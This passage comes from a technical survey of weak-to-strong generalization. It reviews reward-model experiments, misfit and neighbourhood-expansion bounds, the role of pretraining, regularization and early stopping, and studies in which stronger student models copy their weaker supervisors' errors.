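The ChatGPT comparisons are the task closest to how developers train assistants, and they had the worst results. In this experiment the model gives each of two responses a score, r₁ and r₂. Its predicted probability that raters prefer the second response is

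p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₂ − r₁))).

The student trains for one epoch on the supervisor's values of p as weak labels. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never passed 20%, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in compute. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, though they did not train an assistant with the reward model.

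One possible cause is overfitting to the supervisor's errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the raters' real choices often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the single epoch. When Burns and colleagues used ground truth to stop training at the best moment, PGR rose by only about 5 percentage points. Overfitting is therefore part of the problem, but even ideal stopping would leave most of the performance gap.

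They also tested whether the task lacks salience, meaning the relevant concept is hard to draw out of the model's internal representations. Extra training on the text of the conversations alone, which the ceiling model also received, raised PGR by about 10–20 points. Adding ideal stopping brought PGR to about 30–40%, similar to their results on the other tasks.

This fits the salience explanation but could also have another explanation. Some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned what good responses look like from the text itself. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest collecting responses only from weaker models, which they did not do.

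Evidence from open models also links the result to a model's representations. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on public comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. They used Pythia-1B to supervise Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-1B to supervise OLMo-7B, and repeated the experiment on hundreds of pretraining checkpoints of the larger models. Students beat their supervisors only when built on checkpoints from after the earliest stage of pretraining, and further pretraining then brought little improvement.

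Yao and colleagues then measured how well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from each saved version. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' performance (R² ≈ 0.90) and predicted it better than the model's loss on pretraining text did. But the students were linear classifiers on frozen models too, so their performance would partly track probe accuracy by design. The correlation also compares versions saved throughout pretraining, when many of a model's abilities improve together. It does not explain why, at the end of pretraining, a model recovers less on preferences than on other tasks.

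Random disagreement among human raters does not lower PGR if it affects only the test labels. Suppose a fraction e of those labels are flipped at random. A model with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of e + (1 − 2e)a. This shrinks the differences between the supervisor, student and ceiling by the same factor, which cancels out in PGR. With true scores of 70%, 73% and 80%, PGR is 30%. Flipping a fifth of the labels changes the scores to 62%, 63.8% and 68%, and PGR is still 30%. This noise makes the estimate less precise, but it would have to affect training as well to explain a low average.

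Raters' consistent tastes are a more plausible problem. Raters may prefer a response because it is accurate, polite or long, and OpenAI's data mixed several sets of comparisons. A small supervisor may learn to recognise length or tone more easily than accuracy, and its labels would then train the student to favour those features. The student may also have no single concept that matches what the raters preferred. Burns and colleagues tested neither possibility, and they list the difference between language tasks and reward models as an open question.

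The low figure may also be specific to the original data or method. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment, because the ChatGPT comparisons are private. A more direct test would use the same pair of models on public comparisons that are labeled separately for accuracy, tone and length, and measure PGR on each.

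## Why a student can outperform its supervisor

Plain fine-tuning rewards only agreement with the weak labels, so a student that learned them perfectly would repeat its supervisor's answers and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues point out that this should happen with unlimited weak labels. The student can therefore outperform its supervisor only by failing to fit the labels, mostly where they are wrong.

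Suppose a supervisor gets 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong and the student disagrees with it on 20. If 15 of those disagreements fall on the supervisor's mistakes, the student corrects 15 answers, adds 5 new mistakes and ends with 20 wrong. If only 5 do, it corrects 5, adds 15 and ends with 40 wrong. Explaining weak-to-strong generalization requires showing why wrong labels are harder to fit than right ones.

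### The misfit bound

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved that under certain conditions, a student that disagrees with its supervisor is guaranteed to outperform it. They consider tasks where the answer is a number and the loss is squared error. The pretrained layers of both models stay fixed, and fine-tuning only learns a function, typically a linear one, of the features these layers produce.

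Write g for the truth, w for the supervisor's function and s for the student's function after training. Let d(a, b) be the average of (a − b)² over all inputs. The supervisor's error is d(w, g), the student's error is d(s, g), and the misfit is d(s, w). The theorem has three assumptions:

- The functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it.
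- The set contains the truth.
- Training finds the function in the set that fits the weak labels best.

In geometric terms, s is the projection of w onto the set, the point of the set closest to w. The result is

d(s, g) ≤ d(w, g) − d(s, w),

so the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

The proof begins by expanding the supervisor's error:

d(w, g) = d(s, w) + d(s, g) + 2·E[(w − s)(s − g)],

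where E is the average over inputs. The inequality follows if the last term is not negative. To show this, move a small fraction t of the way from s towards g. The new function is a weighted average of s and g, so it is also available to the student. Its misfit is

d(s, w) + 2t·E[(w − s)(s − g)] + t²·d(s, g).

This cannot be smaller than d(s, w), because s already fits the weak labels best. The two terms containing t therefore sum to at least zero. Dividing them by t and letting t shrink to zero gives E[(w − s)(s − g)] ≥ 0, which completes the proof.

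Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08. The student's error is then at most 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. Researchers can measure the misfit using only the weak labels, so if the assumptions hold, they can put a lower limit on the gain without any ground truth.

An even smaller example shows which errors disappear. Suppose the correct answer to each of two questions is 1, and the student must give the same number for both. The supervisor answers 1.6 and 0.8, for an average squared error of 0.20. The student's best fit to those answers is 1.2, which has a squared error of 0.04 and an average squared misfit to the supervisor's answers of 0.16. The student can't reproduce the part of the supervisor's error that differs between the questions, but it keeps the part they share, which is an average overestimate of 0.2.

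The gain here equals the misfit exactly, as it does whenever the student's functions form a linear space. In that case, the small step in the proof can go away from g as well as toward it, which forces the last term to be zero. Charikar and colleagues found that the gain and misfit were also nearly equal in simulations with small networks, where the supervisor had two layers and the student eight.

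### When the assumptions fail

If the student can reproduce its supervisor exactly, the best fit is the supervisor's own function, so the misfit and the gain are both zero. Greater capacity therefore does not help by itself, and enough of it removes the guarantee of improvement. A large language model can presumably reproduce most of a small model's answers when all its weights are trainable, so the theorem does not explain why it doesn't copy them in practice.

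If the student's set does not contain the truth, misfit can be harmful. Suppose the correct answers in the two-question example are 1.6 and 0.8, and the supervisor gives exactly those answers. The student still answers 1.2 to both, so the misfit of 0.16 is entirely the student's error. Charikar and colleagues produced this case by swapping the two networks, so that the eight-layer network supervised the two-layer one. The student's loss of accuracy matched its misfit.

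Charikar and colleagues also made the larger network worse than the smaller one by giving both less training data. In the original simulation, both networks learned their features from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each. With only five tasks and 250 examples each, the two-layer network learned better features, and the eight-layer student did worse than its supervisor. The researchers conclude that the model with better representations should count as the strong one.

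A second theorem covers students that can approximate the true function but not match it exactly. If the best function available to the student has an error of ε, the bound gains a term proportional to √ε, plus terms that account for the finite number of weak labels. If ε were 0.01 and the unknown constant multiplying √ε were 1, the √ε term would raise the bound in the invented example from 0.12 to 0.22, which no longer guarantees an improvement on the supervisor's 0.20. The other terms shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them requires sixteen times as many labels.

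These terms matter on real data. Charikar and colleagues trained models to predict properties of molecules, using a 12-layer pretrained transformer as the student and eight two-layer transformers as supervisors. On one dataset, the student's error was above the simple bound (the supervisor's error minus the misfit) with all eight supervisors. With the best supervisor, the bound was 0.90 and the student's error was 1.07. With the worst, they were 1.20 and 1.24. The supervisor with the lowest bound still produced the best student, so the bound was useful for choosing a supervisor, but calculating it requires ground truth to measure each supervisor's error.

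### Extending the bound to classification

Language experiments mostly use yes-or-no questions and cross-entropy, the loss described in the first section. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) showed in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* that the projection argument works for Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence equals cross-entropy minus a constant that depends only on the labels.

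KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its two arguments matters. Ordinary training minimizes the divergence with the weak labels as the first argument and the student's predictions as the second. The theorem requires the opposite order, so it describes a student trained with a reversed loss.

Another obstacle is that the set of logistic classifiers is not convex, because the average of two is generally not a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student use a weighted average of k classifiers, which adds an error term to the bound. That term shrinks like 1/√k, or like √(c/k) for c classes. For k = 100, √(c/k) is about 0.14 with two classes and 3.2 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suspect this is why ImageNet was their only dataset where misfit and gain did not match more closely as k increased.

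Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the theorem by having the smallest GPT-2 supervise the three larger GPT-2 models on four language datasets, training only classifiers on top of the frozen models. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and larger students had both a higher misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was larger than the gain, whereas the theorem says that, apart from an error term, the gain should be at least as large as the misfit. One reason was that the classifiers could not fully represent the ground truth, since even training on it left a considerable loss. Gain and misfit matched much better when the models were scored against the best strong classifier instead of the ground truth. The theorem also covers only loss, and a lower loss does not guarantee higher accuracy.

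Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, assume neither convexity nor that the student can express the truth. They treat the supervisor as one of many that training could have produced, for example from a different sample of data. Averaged over these possible supervisors, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error, minus the misfit, plus a residual. The residual disappears when the student predicts the average of what the supervisors that could have led to that student would predict, and so drops the mistakes peculiar to any one of them.

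Xu and colleagues prove that a very large student can outperform its supervisor in one kind of linear regression. If the supervisor's weights have random noise of variance B, and there are γ times as many weak labels as input dimensions (with γ below 1), the misfit between student and supervisor approaches B(1 − γ). With B = 0.20 and γ = 0.6, that is 0.08. But the example assumes that the part of the weights common to all supervisors stays bounded as the number of dimensions grows. That part's share of the predictions becomes negligible, so the student can improve on its supervisor by discarding noise, without learning anything useful.

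They also fully fine-tuned GPT-2 models and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. Averaging the labels of several supervisors lowered the student's loss, as the theory suggests. However, most of the students' loss was bias, the part that does not vary between training runs. Larger students improved mainly by reducing this bias, so cancelling random mistakes can explain only a small part of larger students' advantage in these experiments.

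A small misfit also limits how much a student can gain. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit. Since training reduces the misfit, it reduces the largest possible gain. The same limit applies to losses, so the result does not show whether the student will do better or worse than its supervisor.

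### Learning from similar examples

A student can also resist wrong labels because it treats similar examples alike. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes two ways this can help. In pseudolabel correction, the student correctly answers an example that the supervisor labeled wrongly. In coverage expansion, it correctly answers examples that the supervisor did not label.

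In one theoretical example, the supervisor is a rule that labels a movie review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. Otherwise the review gets no label. A review that calls a film an incredible waste of time gets the wrong label, but many of its paraphrases say "horrible" instead and get the right one. Paraphrases are neighbours in this theory. If the student gives neighbours the same answer, it can match the wrong label only by getting many correctly labelled reviews wrong, which increases its training loss.

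Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 reviews, 200 of them wrongly, and the student is right on 720 of the 800 correctly labelled ones, or 90%. Lang and colleagues assume a property called expansion, which means that if a group this large makes up some share of the correctly labelled reviews, at least c times that share of the wrongly labelled reviews are its neighbours. With c = 0.8, the 720 reviews have neighbours among at least 72% of the 200, or 144 reviews. A student that always treats neighbours alike must get those 144 right too. It therefore makes at most 136 mistakes, 80 on the correctly labelled reviews and 56 on the wrongly labelled ones, while the supervisor makes 200.

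The theorem replaces the count of right answers, which requires ground truth, with the student's disagreement with the weak labels. If α is the share of wrong labels, and the student is perfectly consistent between neighbours, then (under some further conditions)

student's error ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 3c/2).

In the example, the student disagrees with at least 80 + 144 = 224 labels. With exactly 224 disagreements, the formula gives a bound of 0.224 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.184, which is looser than 0.136 but still below the supervisor's 0.20. A more general version only requires the student to give most examples the same answer it gives most of their neighbours.

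Disagreement increases the error bound in the result of Lang and colleagues, whereas misfit reduces it in the theorem of Charikar and colleagues. The results are compatible because they concern different students. Charikar and colleagues assume that the student already fits the weak labels as well as it can, so any remaining misfit comes from what it cannot express. Lang and colleagues allow a badly trained student, whose disagreement may be a failure to learn. The amount of disagreement therefore does not show by itself whether a student is good. In both cases, the aim is a student that fits the weak labels as well as its constraints allow, with constraints that prevent it from learning the supervisor's mistakes.

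Coverage expansion works similarly. Suppose every unlabelled review has labelled neighbours, and 20% of those neighbours have wrong labels, spread evenly. If the student is wrong on a share e of the unlabelled reviews and gives their neighbours the same answers, it will disagree with the neighbours' labels at a rate of 0.2(1 − e) + 0.8e, or 0.2 + 0.6e. A measured disagreement of 26% then implies that e is 10%. The theorem also allows for neighbours that are less evenly spread.

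Whether the student outperforms its supervisor depends heavily on the choice of student. A bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a separate weight, can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It then reproduces the weak labels exactly, including their errors, and does no better than chance on reviews containing neither word. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on sentence representations from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that places similar texts close together. They used a paraphrasing model and GPT-4 to generate neighbours and estimate the expansion. The student's figures below are the worst of five runs.

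| True label | Estimated expansion | Supervisor's error | Student's error on labelled reviews | Bound | Student's error on unlabelled reviews | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 5% | 16% | 37% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 37% | 29% | 33% |

The student corrected labels on negative reviews but not on positive ones, where expansion was weaker. On the unlabelled reviews, it did much better than guessing for both classes. The bounds fit this pattern well, but they are not guarantees in practice, because expansion is defined by the worst case over many sets of examples and Lang and colleagues could search only some of them. Their estimates of expansion may therefore be too high. They also needed the true labels to tell which of the supervisor's labels were right. Their only supervisor in this experiment was a two-word rule, which makes simpler mistakes than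 a language model.

Correction should fail when an example's neighbours have the same wrong label, because consistency then reinforces the mistake. The section on copied errors covers experiments with this kind of error.

### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining gives the student the features that determine which examples count as similar and which functions are easy to express. The student does best when those features can express the truth but not the supervisor's mistakes.

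*Discrepancies are Virtue*, a theoretical paper from 2025, analyzes weak-to-strong generalization using intrinsic dimension, the fairly small number of independent directions that fine-tuning effectively uses. The more the student's directions overlap with the supervisor's, the more of the supervisor's random errors the student inherits. Suppose these errors contribute 0.20 to the supervisor's total error, spread evenly over 40 directions, and the student's features include 24 of them. With plenty of weak labels, the student inherits 24/40 of the 0.20, or 0.12, and the other 0.08 is misfit. If the student's features included all 40 directions, it would inherit the full 0.20.

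According to Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue and colleagues (2025) trace how errors pass from supervisor to student through the geometry of their representations. Both explanations depend on the models having different features, not on the student's size as such. However, the overlap account mainly covers random errors, and Xu and colleagues found that bias was the larger part of the error in language models.

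#### Starting close enough to the answer

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a theory of why a student may need pretraining. In the theory, the right answer depends on one direction in a d-dimensional space. Pretraining can find, without labels, the direction along which the inputs vary most. It helps the student to the extent that the two directions agree.

Yao, Wang and colleagues consider tasks in which the answer has no linear or quadratic trend. A student that starts from a random direction in d dimensions has a correlation of about 1/√d with the right direction, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. If the number of training examples grows only in proportion to d, training makes essentially no progress, even on ground-truth labels. The strong ceiling would then be below the supervisor's performance, and there would be no gap to recover.

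A pretrained student can start close enough to the right direction for training to pull it closer. If r is its distance from the right direction, they show that the pull is at least

μr² − φr,

where μ measures the strength of the correct signal and φ the distortion from the supervisor's errors. The pull is certain to point the right way only while r is larger than φ/μ. With invented values of μ = 0.4 and φ = 0.02, that distance is 0.05, or about 3 degrees. The student improves at first and then stalls because of its supervisor's errors.

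For the three kinds of network function that Yao, Wang and colleagues calculated, the guarantee holds only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction, although in simulations a start up to about 50 degrees away could work. A student within 6 degrees would probably already outperform most weak supervisors, so the proof mainly covers cases where little is left to learn after pretraining. The researchers claim that pretraining is essential to weak-to-strong generalization in language models, but acknowledge that the effect can occur without pretraining in other theoretical models.

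*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines how features change during training instead of assuming they are fixed. The supervisor and student are both two-layer networks, and the student is larger. The student uses its prior knowledge to query the supervisor, then trains on a transformed version of the supervisor's outputs. This setup models elicitation more directly than fixed features do. But plain fine-tuning does not choose queries or transform labels this way, so the result may not apply to it.

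#### What linear probes reveal

Burns and colleagues looked for signs of elicitation inside the student. They compared linear probes on a model's existing features with fine-tuning, which can change those features, and averaged test accuracy over some of the language datasets.

| Training of the strong model | Labels for the final probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | Ground truth | 72% |
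| Fine-tuning on weak labels | Ground truth | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on ground truth | No probe | 82% |

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested how easily the correct answer could be read from a strong student model's last layer by training a linear probe on correct labels. The probe was about ten points less accurate than a model fully fine-tuned on correct labels. Fine-tuning the student on weak labels before training the probe closed 60% of that difference, even though the weak labels contained mistakes. The resulting probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers after plain fine-tuning on weak labels, so the student's features contained information that its answers did not use.

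This supports elicitation better than a high PGR does, because it shows a change in the features themselves. It does not provide a way to train a student without ground truth, since the probe needs correct labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that a simpler method trained on weak labels might be able to read the improved features. They mention a similar result from research on spurious correlations, which a later section discusses. The comparison also lacks a control in which the model is fine-tuned on unrelated labels for the same kind of text. Without one, we can't tell how much of the six-point improvement came from information in the weak labels and how much from practice with the format or subject of the task.

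### Limits on training as a rival explanation

Stopping training early or constraining it may keep a network from copying all its supervisor's mistakes, even if the network is able to. Several explanations rely on this effect rather than on better features. Most come from linear regression or random-feature models, networks whose hidden layer keeps its random starting values while only the output layer trains. These models are simple enough to analyze exactly, but they don't learn features.

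#### Regularization and capacity

Regularization discourages complicated solutions, for example by penalizing large weights. A supervisor trained with too little regularization produces noisy labels, and a more strongly regularized student can smooth out that noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi attribute a result of this kind to Moniri and Hassani (2025).

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) examines how much a student can gain this way. A scaling law describes how fast error falls as the amount of data, n, grows. If a supervisor's error falls as n^(−1/4) and a student's as n^(−1/2), then at n = 10,000 the errors are 0.1 and 0.01. When variance dominates the supervisor's error and the supervisor is poorly tuned, a student with well-chosen size and regularization can always achieve a faster rate. When bias dominates, it can do so only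 in some settings. When the supervisor is optimally tuned, the student cannot improve the rate, but it may still reduce the error by a constant factor.

Some of the student's gain may come from a badly trained supervisor, so these results suggest that researchers should tune the supervisor as carefully as the student. Otherwise, they might credit the student's knowledge for an improvement that better training of the supervisor would also have produced.

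#### Early stopping

Gradient descent learns some patterns faster than others. After training for time t on squared error, a linear student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a label component with strength λ. If the correct signal has λ = 1 and the supervisor's noise has λ = 0.01, then at t = 5 the student has learned 99% of the signal but only 5% of the noise. By t = 500, it has learned 99% of the noise too. Stopping early therefore helps whenever the correct signal lies in the components that the student learns fastest.

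Zeinalpour and Najafi credit Medvedev and colleagues (2025) with showing that this can produce weak-to-strong generalization in random-feature models. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (October 2026) describes the effect as a spectral cutoff. The student copies the supervisor's components up to the complexity of the target function, while its own more complex components barely move from their starting values.

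Burns and colleagues' language experiments partly support this explanation, because stopping training at the best moment raised PGR. But students trained to the end still outperformed their supervisors, so unfinished training can explain their gain only if even the full run was short enough to count as unfinished.

#### The amount of weakly labelled data

Zeinalpour and Najafi removed both of these advantages. In their September 2026 paper, the supervisor and student are linear models with the same features and the same training method. Neither uses regularization, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The student can still outperform its supervisor if it trains on the right number of weak labels, m.

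With fewer examples than features, many solutions fit the labels equally well, and the student learns the one with the smallest weights. That solution keeps only the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in the m directions covered by the examples. The student misses too much of the signal if m is too small, and also copies the noise if m is too large.

Whether any range of m lets the student outperform its supervisor depends on the data. In an invented example, the signal contributes 1.0, the supervisor's noise contributes 0.20, and m is 60% of the number of features. If all directions matter equally, the student keeps 60% of the noise but loses 40% of the signal, so its error is 0.12 + 0.40 = 0.52, compared with the supervisor's 0.20. If the signal lies mostly in a few strong directions and the student loses only 5% of it, its error is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate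 the useful range for data whose variance declines across directions as a power law. Depending on the rate of decline and the amount of noise, the range can be a single interval, two separate intervals, or every m below the number of features.

In the next setting, the student has more random features than its supervisor. Either the number of weak labels or the number of features can be the "active bottleneck", the scarcer resource that determines how much of the supervisor's error reaches the student. If labels are scarcer, the student outperforms its supervisor only within a limited range of m, the number of weak labels, and too many labels destroy the gain. If features are scarcer, the student needs more than a certain number of them to outperform its supervisor, and extra labels help by reducing estimation noise. Extra features can therefore help or make no difference, depending on how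 much data there is.

The best evidence that this applies to language models comes from work on distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found that students given more labelled examples eventually overfit to their supervisors and lost the gain, even when the student was much more capable. This matches the predicted decline at large m but does not establish the cause.

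#### Comparing the explanations

The explanations do not exclude each other, and researchers have tested them to very different degrees.

| Explanation | Why the student does not copy some mistakes | Models studied |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit | It cannot express them | Small networks, a molecule model, GPT-2 and Qwen |
| Similar examples | It would have to get correctly labelled neighbours wrong | A linear classifier on SentenceBERT features |
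| Pretraining | It starts with features that favour the right answer | Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, one-direction and two-layer theoretical models |
| Regularization | Training penalizes complicated solutions | Random-feature models |
| Early stopping | It learns them more slowly than the truth | Random-feature models, with indirect support from the GPT-4 family |
| Amount of weak labels | Too few examples reveal them | Linear and random-feature models, with indirect support from distillation |

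Pretraining is the best-supported cause in language models, because the checkpoint experiments vary pretraining while keeping the architecture the same. The misfit tests show that disagreement and gain rise together, which almost any explanation would predict.

The effects of early stopping and the amount of data are especially hard to separate in existing language experiments. In a single epoch, every additional training step uses new weak labels, so a student that trains for longer also sees more of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues' reward models often got worse before their only epoch ended, which fits both explanations. A more informative experiment would train some students for many epochs on a small set of weak labels and others for the same number of steps on new ones. Only the students with new labels should lose their advantage over the supervisor if the number of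 labels matters, while both groups should lose it if training time does.

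## When the student copies its supervisor's errors

A supervisor's errors are imitable when they follow a pattern the student can learn. For example, if the supervisor gets every long question wrong, the student needs to learn only one extra rule to reproduce those errors. Two sets of weak labels with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different students, depending on how imitable their errors are.

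### Labels with equal accuracy but different mistakes

Burns and colleagues first tested this with linear probes on SciQ, a set of science questions. They took the internal features of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and gave each supervisor only the first few. Each student received those features and more, so it could reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 examples and used them to assign hard labels to another 13,000. The students were barely more accurate than their supervisors, and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right. The students did not copy everything, probably because the data were limited and training included light regularization.

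The researchers then took correct labels and flipped some at random, until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisors' had been. This time the students scored well above the accuracy of their labels. If 30% of the labels are flipped, nothing in the questions predicts which ones, so the best way to predict the labels of new examples is to give the correct answers, which match 70% of them.

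In a third version, the researchers took labels from a probe with 300 features and flipped some at random. Students recovered roughly the probe's original accuracy, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

Burns and colleagues also built artificial labels for several language datasets. They matched the error rate of a real weak supervisor each time but chose different labels to flip:

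- random examples;
- the longest prompts;
- the shortest prompts;
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident;
- the examples that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence.

PGR varied widely between these sets. Students trained on randomly flipped labels generalized well, so an experimenter who simulates a weak supervisor by corrupting labels at random will probably overestimate how well a student would generalize from a real one.

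During training, students with a real weak supervisor often improved at first and then began to learn its errors. When the labels on the longest prompts were flipped instead, students learned the errors much sooner. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout. A simple way to check whether a weak supervisor's errors are learnable is to take a practice task with known answers and train a small classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the weak label is wrong. If the classifier does better than guessing on new questions, the errors have a pattern that a student might also learn.

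### Writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", to every prompt and asked for the student's opinion. The student could then match its training labels perfectly by repeating that verdict.

| Training method | Approximate PGR on the original tasks | PGR with the verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
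| Plain fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence loss | 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The confidence loss, an added training term that rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions, still helped on several tasks, but its average effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

A real student trained on human judgements would find copying harder, because it would have to predict what a person would say rather than simply read it. Still, the result shows that knowing the right answer does not guarantee that a student will give it. On the same tasks, students had earlier recovered a fifth or more of the gap, but nearly all of that recovery disappeared once copying became trivial.

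### Overfitting to the supervisor

Ordinary overfitting means memorizing particular training examples, which leads to poor performance on new ones. A student can overfit to its supervisor without seeing any example twice, because it learns the supervisor's pattern of mistakes, which also applies to new examples. This would explain why ChatGPT reward models with a large gap to their supervisor often got worse within a single epoch. When the gap was small, accuracy usually rose throughout training.

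A validation set with weak labels does not reliably detect when a student copies its supervisor's errors. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on all long prompts, which make up 10% of the data, and right on everything else. A student that has learned only the intended task is always right but matches only 90% of the weak labels. If it then learns to copy the supervisor's errors on long prompts, its validation score rises from 90% to 100% while its true accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

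The PGR gains that Burns and colleagues report from using ground truth to decide when to stop training may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. On language tasks with a large gap between student and supervisor, ground-truth stopping beat weak-label stopping by 15 points under plain fine-tuning but by only about 5 with the confidence loss, so the confidence loss prevented much of the overfitting.

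Restraining the student in more general ways did not work as well. Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger penalties on large weights or from limiting how much fine-tuning could change each layer. Adding random noise to the weak labels made the students imitate the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but they ended up no more accurate.

To detect overfitting, an experimenter can save the student at regular intervals during training and plot its accuracy on ground truth and on held-out weak labels. The student may be overfitting if its accuracy on ground truth starts to fall while its accuracy on weak labels does not. Without ground truth, the best available option is to use similar tasks with known answers to decide how long to train.

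### How often students agree with their supervisors

Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test examples on which the two give the same answer. If a student were always right, its agreement with the supervisor would equal the supervisor's accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that under plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than that, on all three kinds of task and at every model size, so the students must have repeated some of their supervisors' mistakes.

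On yes-or-no tasks, an experimenter can calculate how many. A student that disagrees with its supervisor either corrects a mistake or makes a new one. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy, s the student's and A their agreement. Corrections and new mistakes together make up 1 − A of the examples, and corrections exceed new mistakes by s − w. The share of all examples on which the student repeats a mistake is therefore

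(1 − w + A − s) / 2.

Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the student scores 76%, and they agree on 84% of examples. The student repeats the supervisor's mistakes on (30 + 84 − 76) / 2 = 19% of examples, which is nearly two-thirds of the supervisor's errors. It corrects the supervisor on another 11% of examples and makes new mistakes on 5%.

If agreement is lower than the student's accuracy, the student matches the true answers more often than it matches the supervisor's labels, and the formula implies that it repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw this in a few of the cases where the confidence loss worked best.

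A student may make the same mistake as its supervisor without copying it, since two models can independently fail on the same hard question. The ceiling model provides a baseline because it never saw the weak labels. If, in this illustration, it also gives the wrong answer on 8% of the examples the supervisor gets wrong, only about 11 of the 19 points are likely to come from imitation.

#### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

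Larger students agreed less with their supervisors than smaller ones did, especially where the supervisor was wrong. Agreement also fell with size on chess and reward modelling. This is surprising, because the larger students had more capacity to fit the labels and trained on the same objective. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when fine-tuning data are limited. They cite distillation studies by Furlanello and colleagues (2018) and Stanton and colleagues (2021), in which models had similar difficulty matching another model's predictions despite having enough capacity.

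However, a larger student does not always gain more from weak labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students of several sizes on general-knowledge questions. Recovery is measured from the student's own untrained score, as in the earlier example with OLMo2-13B.

| Supervisor (score) | Student | Untrained | Weak labels | Ground truth | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | OLMo2-1B | 43.1% | 49.0% | 49.6% | 90.8% |
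| OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 48.3% |
| OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6% | 59.2% | 61.9% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

Recovery fell steeply as student size increased for OLMo2 but not for Qwen3. The largest student in each family started roughly 30 points above its supervisor, so this gap does not explain why the families differ. Label accuracy may matter, since the OLMo2 supervisor was wrong more than half the time. Where student and supervisor are the same model, the improvement can't come from another model's knowledge, and the student may mostly have learned the format of the questions.

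Whether a student repeats its supervisor's mistakes also depends on which mistakes it was already inclined to make. Li and Cai note that gains depend on how well the two models' knowledge complements each other, as well as on how accurate each one is. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses the same idea to explain how a student that scores 60% could learn from a supervisor that scores 70% and end up at 75%. It measures how similar the two models are before training and checks whether this predicts the gain, across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Measuring similarity takes little enough compute to do before choosing a supervisor.

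#### Why the trend may not last

Pretraining had not taught the students in these experiments to imitate weak models, so they had no particular reason to be good at predicting a small model's answers. But pretraining does teach a language model to predict what people write, and a more capable model should do this better. A human supervisor's mistakes may therefore become easier to imitate as the student grows, even though a small model's mistakes became harder to imitate. Burns and colleagues expect that this difference could make present results look too good.

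More data could have a similar effect. If larger students avoid copying a supervisor's errors partly because they are trained on too few examples to learn them, collecting far more human labels would weaken that protection. An experimenter can test for this risk by training a separate copy of the student to predict the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, and tracking how well it predicts them as model size and the number of labels change.

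### Spurious correlations

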